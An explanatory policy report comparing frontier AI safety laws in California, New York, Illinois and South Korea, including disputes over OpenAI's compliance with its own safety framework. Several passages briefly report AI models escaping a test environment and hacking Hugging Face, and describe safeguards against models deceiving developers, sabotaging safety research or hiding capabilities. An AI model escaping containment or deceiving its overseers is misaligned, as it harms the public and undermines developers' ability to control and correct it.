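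Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and argues that a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks. This may be a slight exaggeration, because the act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document with no protocols arguably isn't a framework. But the committee's phrase "whether and how" supports the group's reading, and a very minimal protocol would probably satisfy the definition on either reading.

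The more precise a promise is, the easier it is to enforce. In its August 2025 framework, for example, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test, and anyone with the score can check whether a model meets that limit. Whether a company has kept a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards is much easier to dispute. A company that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to write vaguely, or to keep its firmest promises out of the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

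The act doesn't prevent the second tactic, because it doesn't require a company to put all its safety policies into one framework. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on research by the watchdog group the Midas Project, reports that Anthropic published a separate, thinner compliance document just before the law took effect and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The duty to comply might then do little for safety even if every company obeyed it.

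Good faith is a defense to the ban on misleading statements, but not to the duty to comply with one's own framework. A developer doesn't violate the ban if its statement "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless statement isn't protected. If a company sincerely misread its framework and released a model too early, it might escape liability for announcing that it had complied, but it would still have broken the framework. A court could, however, treat the violation as less severe because of the company's good faith and reduce the penalty.

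SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a company had promised in its framework to withhold a model, but had already agreed to supply it to a federal agency, California might be unable to use the promise to block that delivery.

The attorney general also has to find out about a breach. The act doesn't provide for audits or inspections, so the best source may be the company's own staff. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a violation of the act to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Breaking the framework violates the act, so an engineer in such a role is protected when reporting that the company skipped a promised safeguard. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these concerns and generally share the disclosures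 with their officers and directors every quarter. Earlier versions of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed them.

### Taking the promise back

If a developer materially changes its framework, SB 53 requires only that it publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't bar changes that weaken the framework, require a good justification, or let any official reject it. As Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it, a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy.

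A developer has 30 days after modifying its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, which implies that a change can take effect before the public hears of it. On that reading, a company could drop a promise, immediately release a model that the promise would have blocked, and publish the new framework four weeks later. The attorney general might object that the company must comply with its published framework, so the old promise binds it until the new version is out. The text doesn't settle this. Under the EU Code, by comparison, a signatory has five business days to send an updated framework to the AI Office, which can at least question the reasons for the change.

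The other duties would make it awkward to change the framework quietly. On the day of release, the company would have to publish a transparency report covering the steps it took to fulfill its framework. The company would have to describe compliance with a version nobody outside had seen, or risk misleading readers into thinking it had followed the old one. Since a misleading statement about compliance is itself a violation, a careful company would probably publish the new framework first.

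It seems much harder for a developer to avoid a penalty by rewriting its framework after breaking it, because the act penalizes a failure to comply, and a later amendment wouldn't change what the framework required on the day of the release. So the duty to comply mainly catches companies that break a promise without changing it first, through carelessness, haste or a misreading of their own rules. The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned an alleged breach of this kind.

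### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at that level could remove bottlenecks that now limit cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wasn't certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. But the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three cyber tests, which use hacking puzzles, real vulnerabilities in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network, so OpenAI couldn't rule that out and applied the High classification as a precaution.

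The Midas Project then accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that the High classification required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

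Some of the best evidence for the allegation came from OpenAI itself. The company wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it didn't check the model's actions in real time and so couldn't prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this fell short of what a "Safeguards Report" on internal deployment would need.

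OpenAI argued that its framework didn't require the safeguards in this case. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53.

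Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI also gave the critics some support by acknowledging in the system card that the existing wording could give the impression that any internal deployment at the High level requires the safeguards.

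OpenAI's reading also has an evidence problem. The company admitted that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't show that the model lacked this capability, and noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI assumed the worst about the model's cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but accepted the lack of evidence on autonomy as good enough, even though its tests there were weaker.

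SB 53 doesn't specify who interprets an unclear framework. In contract cases, courts often read ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, and the act's instruction to construe it liberally supports doing the same here. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts tend to want a clear breach before they impose a penalty. The attorney general would probably also have to show that GPT-5.3-Codex was above the compute threshold for a frontier model, because the framework SB 53 requires is for frontier models.

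Even if the Midas Project is right, it doesn't follow that OpenAI had to withhold the model until the safeguards were ready. It could have amended its framework before release to include the condition about autonomy, and published a justification. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before launch. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plan and change it as needed.

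The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty or ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. In July, after the Hugging Face hack, some experts again raised the safeguards, doubting that OpenAI had properly implemented them for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

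In September the Midas Project made a second, simpler allegation. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the requirements of SB 53. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework committed OpenAI to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It again said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

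OpenAI's commitments to mitigate depend on the tiers, so a company that never assigns a tier never triggers the safeguards it promised for that tier. The case also shows how little SB 53 itself limits. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the alleged violation is that it left out the tiers.

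By the end of September, the California attorney general's office had announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack and related incidents, and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When the state sued OpenAI in November, the caption of its complaint cited the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

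### The case for disclosure first

California chose a law this mild partly because of an argument about timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's expert group, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence now that legislators can use later. Companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the technical expertise, and the government checks their claims about those practices.

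Others defend the law on similar grounds. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, saw it as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes disclosure as a way to gather the information future policy will need. According to Gallagher's summary, Dean Ball considers the lack of prescribed standards arguably a strength, because policymakers can't define best practices for a technology that changes this fast.

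There is also a political case for SB 53, since a law that other states are willing to copy may reduce risk more than a stricter one that never passes. In his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states while no comprehensive federal framework exists. Several state bills have since followed a similar pattern, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around requiring companies to publish and implement safety frameworks.

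The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is decent evidence for this view. A small nonprofit could check a large company's conduct against its promises because both were in public documents. The Hugging Face hack is evidence against it, because SB 53 was meant to generate evidence about dangerous AI but didn't require a report on one of the most informative incidents of its first year. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they don't regard SB 53 as definitive.

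Critics reply that California gave away too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says in its headline that the law "trades away safety and liability provisions" and attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list of amendments supports part of this. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty by 90%, and took risk assessments of internal models out of public view. But none of the listed amendments removed a ban on release. They mostly made it harder to check on companies and punish them, and California had already turned away from stricter safety duties when Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

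Losing the audits does the most damage to the argument for disclosure first, which depends on verifying what developers disclose as well as trusting it. As Americans for Responsible Innovation points out, the California Report itself warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent verification. Without audits, the state depends on whistleblowers, journalists and its general investigative powers. Those powers may yield little information. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

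Audits alone wouldn't fix a weak framework, though. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its SB 53 document because the document commits the company to so little. She prefers the model of financial accounting, where an expert nonprofit, rather than the companies being audited, writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* more directly proposes that the government vet the most powerful models before release and bar any that fail. This would create a duty to halt, and the government, not the developer, would decide when it applied. It would also require far more capacity than the federal government now has. The federal center that conducts voluntary model testing has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too small for reliable assessments.

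The evidence dilemma is a good reason not to write detailed technical limits into a statute in 2025, but a weaker reason to let a company release a model it has itself found unacceptably dangerous. Like California, the EU Code largely lets the developer set the standard of acceptable risk, but it still requires the developer to act on its own conclusion. California could have required the same without first knowing how to measure every risk.

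## New York's ban on unreasonably risky deployment and its removal

Unlike SB 53, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contained a duty to halt when New York's legislature passed it in June 2025. Under the bill, a large developer couldn't deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even when the developer's own policies allowed deployment. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to remove the ban. California's SB 1047, which failed earlier, had included the same standard.

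### SB 1047 and "unreasonable risk"

The California legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. If there was an "unreasonable risk" that such a model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer couldn't have released it, or used it except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law.

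SB 1047 listed three main kinds of critical harm: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; and crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. The last two counted only if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also covered other harms of comparable severity, but it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

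Several other duties supported the ban. Before training a model, the developer had to be able to shut it down quickly and had to write a safety protocol describing when it would do so. Before release, it had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and take reasonable care to install appropriate safeguards. From 2026, it would also have needed an independent audit every year.

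The bill didn't define "unreasonable". The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which explains and defends that California bill, calls unreasonable risk an "extremely common legal standard" that means a risk a reasonable person would not find reasonable. That definition is circular, but judges have a lot of practice applying the standard. In negligence cases, American courts commonly weigh the likelihood and severity of a harm against the burden of avoiding it. A 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million, which a leading model could easily earn back, so a purely financial comparison might favor release. A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, and it's hard to imagine a court accepting that for a commercial product.

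SB 1047 listed factors that courts could consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: how good its protocol was, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The list applied to the duties of care and not to the ban, but a judge would probably have considered the same factors for both.

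In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. That left open whether a ban on unreasonable risk was a good idea, and New York legislators tried such a ban again the following spring.

### The ban that New York passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), made it illegal for large developers to deploy a frontier model when this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime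 if a person did it.

New York's ban had a higher damage threshold than the one in California's SB 1047, and it was also narrower because it applied only if deploying the model would itself "create" the risk. A developer whose competitors had already released equally dangerous models could argue that one more made little difference. SB 1047 left less room for this argument because its ban depended on the risk from the model, and its exception for information available elsewhere didn't apply to information from other models the bill covered.

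New York also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people do with its model. Harm that another person inflicted counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. An earlier print of the bill was stricter on developers, requiring only that the developer had made it substantially easier or more likely for the person to inflict the harm.

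The word "probable" could have seriously weakened the ban. If a developer's tests had suggested a 1 in 50 chance that terrorists would use its model to kill hundreds of people, most people would have called the risk unreasonable. But the developer could have argued that an attack with a 2% chance isn't a probable consequence, so it doesn't count as critical harm. A court might well have rejected this reading, because the ban would then have covered little of the risk from weapons, where the main danger is misuse. The clause didn't apply to harm that a model did by itself.

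The ban also covered some internal use, because the original act defined "deploy" to include using a model, except to train, develop or evaluate it or to comply with the law. A company that withheld a dangerous model from customers but let its own staff use it for ordinary programming would have been deploying it. The exception for development covered only work on the model itself, so using a dangerous model to help build its successor probably counted as deployment too. The amended act, like SB 53, defines deployment as making a model available to others.

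### Who would have judged the risk, and on what evidence

The developer would have been the first to judge whether a deployment was unreasonably risky, since it didn't need anyone's approval to release a model. Before deployment, it had to publish its safety protocol and send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, but neither could reject the protocol. Only the attorney general could sue under the act. If she sued because she thought a deployment was unreasonably risky, a judge would decide whether it was.

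Under the EU Code, by contrast, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. In New York, a company could have followed its protocol perfectly and still broken the law, because a court could have found that the protocol tolerated too much risk. The court could also have issued an injunction ordering the company to stop. Gluck's comparison lists injunctions among the attorney general's options because it dates from October 2025 and describes this version of the act.

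The attorney general wouldn't have had to wait for anyone to get hurt, because creating the risk was itself the violation. The clause didn't mention withdrawing a model after release. But a company that runs a model on its own servers keeps making it available, so the attorney general could have argued that the company was still deploying it and had to stop if new evidence made the risk unreasonable.

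It's less clear whether a developer could have violated the ban without being at fault. Gluck calls the ban "strict liability", which normally means liability without fault. This is partly right, since the clause applied even if the developer was careful and didn't know about the danger. But a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable, and a disaster doesn't prove that it was. Suppose a developer ran excellent tests, missed a capability that nobody could have found, and released the model. A judge could have held that the developer violated the ban because the risk existed anyway, or that a risk no careful developer could detect isn't unreasonable. Unlike SB 1047, the New York act gave courts no list of factors to consider, even for related duties.

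Most of the evidence would have come from the developer. Its protocol had to describe in detail how it would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk and whether the model could be misused, be modified, evade control, or be used to create another dangerous model. The developer also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure, and keep the records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. The attorney general could demand the protocol with almost no redactions. The act gave her no similar right to the test results, so she would probably have needed a subpoena or a lawsuit to get them.

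A separate clause required the developer to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deployment, to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This overlapped with the ban, but the ban mattered when safeguards were arguably appropriate and the remaining risk was still unreasonable. A company might install the best filters available and find that its testers can still get working instructions for a nerve agent in an afternoon. It could argue that the best available safeguards are by definition appropriate, but the ban would have prohibited deployment while the remaining risk was unreasonable. The ban mattered even more in SB 1047, where the safeguards clause required only reasonable care.

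### How the ban disappeared

Hochul had until December 20, 2025 to sign or veto the bill. Shortly before the deadline, she proposed replacing its entire text with a minimally changed version of SB 53, Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Her draft would require developers to publish their test results, but Lapowsky points out that they could still release a model that had failed the tests. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also listed the ban among the provisions that the draft removed.

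The sponsors then won some things back, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but not the ban. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that the deal left out the part that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models. The formal steps took longer:

- **June 12, 2025:** both houses pass the RAISE Act, with the ban.
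- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signs that same text.
- **January 6 and 8, 2026:** legislators introduce the amending bill, first in the Assembly and then in the Senate.
- **January 28, 2026:** the Senate passes it by 58 votes to 1.
- **March 11, 2026:** the Assembly passes it.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs it, and it becomes Chapter 96 of the year's laws.
- **January 1, 2027:** the amended act takes effect.

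The vote count and chapter number come from AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*.

The text that Hochul signed in December was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026. Eight days after that date, she signed the amendment that postponed it. Read literally, the original act, including the ban, was therefore in force for about a week. The usual account, that the ban was removed before it took effect, is still right in substance, because both houses had already voted to repeal the ban and developers had little reason to change their plans.

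For more than three months, the text of the law that Hochul had signed contained the ban. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, warned that the agreed revisions weren't yet part of the enacted text. Other summaries presented the ban as law. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, marks the act as enacted and says that it prohibits deployments that pose critical harm risks. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* likewise says that developers may not deploy a model that creates an unreasonable risk.

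There is similar confusion about the audit and whistleblower provisions. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* says that the 2026 amendments dropped an annual independent audit and a section protecting whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists the audit as a requirement. But the text that Hochul signed contains neither provision. Legislators had removed both from the earlier print before the June vote, as MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reported that month. Bores explained that his office thought New York's labor law already provided most, if not all, of the whistleblower section's protections.

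### What else went, and what remains

The amending bill, A. 9449 in its Assembly version, repealed and replaced the whole RAISE article.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | At an unreasonable risk of critical harm | At an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None based on risk |
| Internal use | Under the same ban, with exceptions | Under the same ban, with exceptions | Framework and risk summaries |
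| Safeguards before release | Reasonable care to install them | Required | Framework describes how the developer handles them |
| Annual independent audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No |
| Injunctions | Yes | Yes | None in the act |
| Main size test | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $100 million on training frontier models in total | Over $500 million in annual revenue |

When New York removed the ban, it also removed the duties to install safeguards and to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. It dropped a clause covering models that a developer makes by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this exempted Chinese developers. Developers must still publish their safety plans, but IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that they no longer have to do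 so before releasing a model.

The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. The original act covered a model doing something no user had asked for, if the incident was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's models breaking out of a test environment and hacking Hugging Face would probably have qualified, assuming the act applied to them. The amended act uses California's categories, most of which require someone to have been hurt.

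In one respect the amendments widened the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new text has no "probable consequence" or "substantial factor" requirement. The amended act instead uses California's concept of catastrophic risk, under which a foreseeable and material risk is enough. The developer with the 2% chance of a terrorist attack would find it much harder to argue that the act doesn't cover this risk. But the act only requires the developer to assess, describe and report it.

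Most of what remains in New York's law comes from California's: the framework and the duty to comply with it, the transparency report, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. New York made some of these requirements slightly stricter. Its frameworks must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A vague sentence about executives using their judgment might meet California's requirement but not New York's. A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months also needs New York's new office to agree to the schedule.

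That office, in the state's Department of Financial Services, has no close equivalent in California. It will receive incident reports and risk summaries, publish a list of registered developers, charge them for its running costs, and report on frontier model safety every year from 2028. It can also make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements.

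The office probably could not bring the ban back by regulation. It may implement the act's provisions, but the legislature repealed the provision that a rule against releasing dangerous models would implement. The office might be able to specify how much detail a framework needs about risk thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. That could make a developer's promises easier to enforce, but the developer would still decide whether to promise to halt deployment.

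### The arguments over the ban

Hochul objected in her approval memo that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She didn't single out the ban, but it was one of the least specific parts of the bill. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argued more directly in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI at the expense of legislative oversight* that the bill gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk.

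This overstates the attorney general's power, since she would have had to persuade a judge. Defenders of SB 1047 had already answered the broader complaint by pointing out that the law routinely requires people to act reasonably. But courts usually apply that standard with the help of earlier cases and settled professional practice, and frontier AI has little of either. A developer could have faced a large fine over a risk that had harmed nobody, under a standard that no court had yet applied to an AI model.

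The vagueness objection is therefore fair, but it is a better argument for clarifying the ban than for removing it. The legislature could have added a list of considerations like the one in SB 1047, or protected developers that met a recognized safety standard. The amendments made the law more specific only about what developers must publish.

The New York bill had largely addressed the objection that a developer shouldn't be liable for crimes that strangers commit with its product. Besides setting conditions on harm that other people inflict, it let a developer argue that someone else was responsible, and it gave victims no right to sue under the act. According to the SB 1047 summary, developers can already be liable under ordinary tort law if they fail to take reasonable care and foreseeable harm results. The bill's real novelty was that it let the state act before harm occurred. This seems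 like an advantage for a disaster that could kill hundreds of people, since damages afterward are a poor substitute for prevention and might exceed what the company can pay.

Industry groups mostly argued instead that each state would end up with its own AI rules. Leading the Future is a political action committee funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. In an advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, it accused the RAISE Act of "creating a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), lobbyists pushed for a text closer to SB 53, arguing that state bills should be uniform. After the signing, Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology companies, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing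 patchwork policy".

The patchwork argument is stronger against paperwork requirements than against the ban. Different forms and deadlines in every state burden even a company whose models are safe, but a company that avoids unreasonable risks can comply with a ban on them everywhere at once. The amendments dropped the ban, yet they kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and added a filing requirement that California doesn't have. A more serious version of the argument is that developers usually release a model across the whole country, so a New York judge who found one too dangerous might in practice have decided the matter for every state. People can reasonably dispute whether a single state should have that power, particularly when the federal government is hostile to state AI laws. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to challenge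 state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

A ban can also discourage developers from looking for danger. A company that finds its model can help make a bioweapon has created the best evidence against itself, and the RAISE Act would have made it keep that evidence for years. Ignorance was no defense in principle, because the ban depended on the risk and not on what the developer knew, but the attorney general would have struggled to prove a risk that nobody had measured. The bill made developers describe their testing procedure but set no minimum standard for it, so a company could have tested lightly. SB 1047 dealt with this better by requiring an assessment before release and an annual outside audit, and by making the rigor of the developer's investigation relevant in court. The amended RAISE Act doesn't remove the problem either, since a developer that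 finds something alarming has to publish a summary of it, although it can then release the model.

The sponsors didn't get the ban, but they presented the result as a win. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Hochul wrote that the state was setting a national standard for AI regulation. Lapowsky reported that the governor's first draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked for. One source who had seen the draft thought the political action committee had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson denied this, saying that campaign donations have no impact on government decisions.

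Lapowsky's article also reported a complaint that copying SB 53 would be largely redundant, because large developers already had to follow it in California. The main difference would be that a second attorney general could punish violations, and one source saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it. That's too harsh on the final deal, which requires faster incident reporting and lets an office demand more information. But for a company deciding whether to release a dangerous model, New York's law now adds little to California's, except that a second state can penalize the company for breaking its own promises.

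## Illinois, South Korea and China

Illinois has become the third American state to pass a law that penalizes a frontier developer for breaking its own promises. The law follows California's closely and doesn't make release depend on risk. South Korea requires developers to reduce the risks of their largest models, and a minister can give orders to companies that don't comply. China requires companies to complete a safety assessment and a government filing before they offer a chatbot to the public. This rule can keep a product off the market, but the assessment mostly covers illegal or offensive output, not catastrophic risk.

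### Illinois adds an audit to the California model

Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to July 7 and describes the act as modeled substantially on the California and New York laws. As that description suggests, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses essentially the same definitions as SB 53 and gives large frontier developers the same four main duties, though with New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents. It also requires them to file an annual disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, pay a fee, and hire an independent auditor every year.

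The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The penalty clause covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and these companies already have frameworks because California requires them. The attorney general could try to penalize a company in 2027 for breaking its framework, but the company would have a good defense because Illinois doesn't require it to comply with any framework until 2028.

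No clause prohibits a developer from releasing a model because of its risk. The framework rules use California's loose wording rather than New York's stricter version, so, as in California, a developer must hold back a dangerous model only if it has promised to.

Only the filing rule can delay a release. It is nearly identical to New York's and carries the same daily penalty. The statement developers file must contain ownership and contact details and "all the information required by the Agency", which might let the agency ask about the models. Even if it can, the act gives the agency no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

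The audit is the main addition to the California model. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

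Illinois's audit requirement partly fills the gap left when California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could ask to see the internal evidence that outsiders could not check. If the company had broken its framework, the auditor would have to describe the deviation in a report that also goes to the attorney general.

But a developer doesn't have to wait for the audit before releasing a model. It could launch one the week after an audit and not face the next for almost a year. The auditor can recommend changes but can't order them. The audit covers whether the company followed its own rules, not whether the model is safe. Gallagher's objection to audits in California applies here too, because a company that promises very little will pass easily.

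If the agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, a developer can choose to follow it instead and counts as complying with the Illinois act to that extent. The federal document must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way and require audits, but the act doesn't specifically require it to make companies keep their own promises. Depending on what the agency accepts, a developer could escape the duty to keep its promises, which is the only duty in the act that might stop a release.

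The act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so cities such as Chicago can't ban dangerous releases themselves.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, so few large developers could avoid all of them. The combined penalties are still small. The Illinois maximums match New York's, so from 2028 a company that broke its own framework once could owe up to $1 million in each of the three states, or $3 million in total.

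### South Korea's duty to mitigate

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. The act has transparency rules for generative AI, further duties for "high-impact" AI, and safety rules for "high-performance" AI. Whether a system is high-impact depends on its use. CSET's translation of the act under its full name, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment as one high-impact use. The high-performance rules are aimed at frontier models.

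South Korea's compute threshold is 10^26 operations in total during training, the same number as in the American laws. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* gives it as operations per second, but that unit measures a computer's speed. To qualify, a system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

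These criteria may cover very few models. When the act took effect, the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met them, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The risk criterion is probably easier to meet now, since OpenAI has released a model that it rates "critical" for cybersecurity. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, the compute threshold may still exclude many leading models.

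Developers of qualifying models must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life cycle, manage safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that gives the details. Large foreign companies submit their results through a local representative, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim.

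The Korean duty to mitigate is stronger than anything in SB 53 and closer to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. As these law firms describe it, the duty shares Article 55's main weakness, which is that it sets no level of risk that is too high for release.

In South Korea, the minister can order a company to suspend or correct a breach. Accounts differ on whether such an order can take a model off the market. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) states that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. If so, the minister could take a dangerous model offline even if its developer had met every requirement.

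Most other accounts tie the power to a breach of the act. According to Shin & Kim, investigations begin when the minister learns of an actual or suspected violation or receives a complaint about one, and sanctions follow non-compliance. Asia News Network likewise describes corrective orders for companies that fail to comply. This narrower reading seems more likely, though the question won't be settled until the ministry's first contested order.

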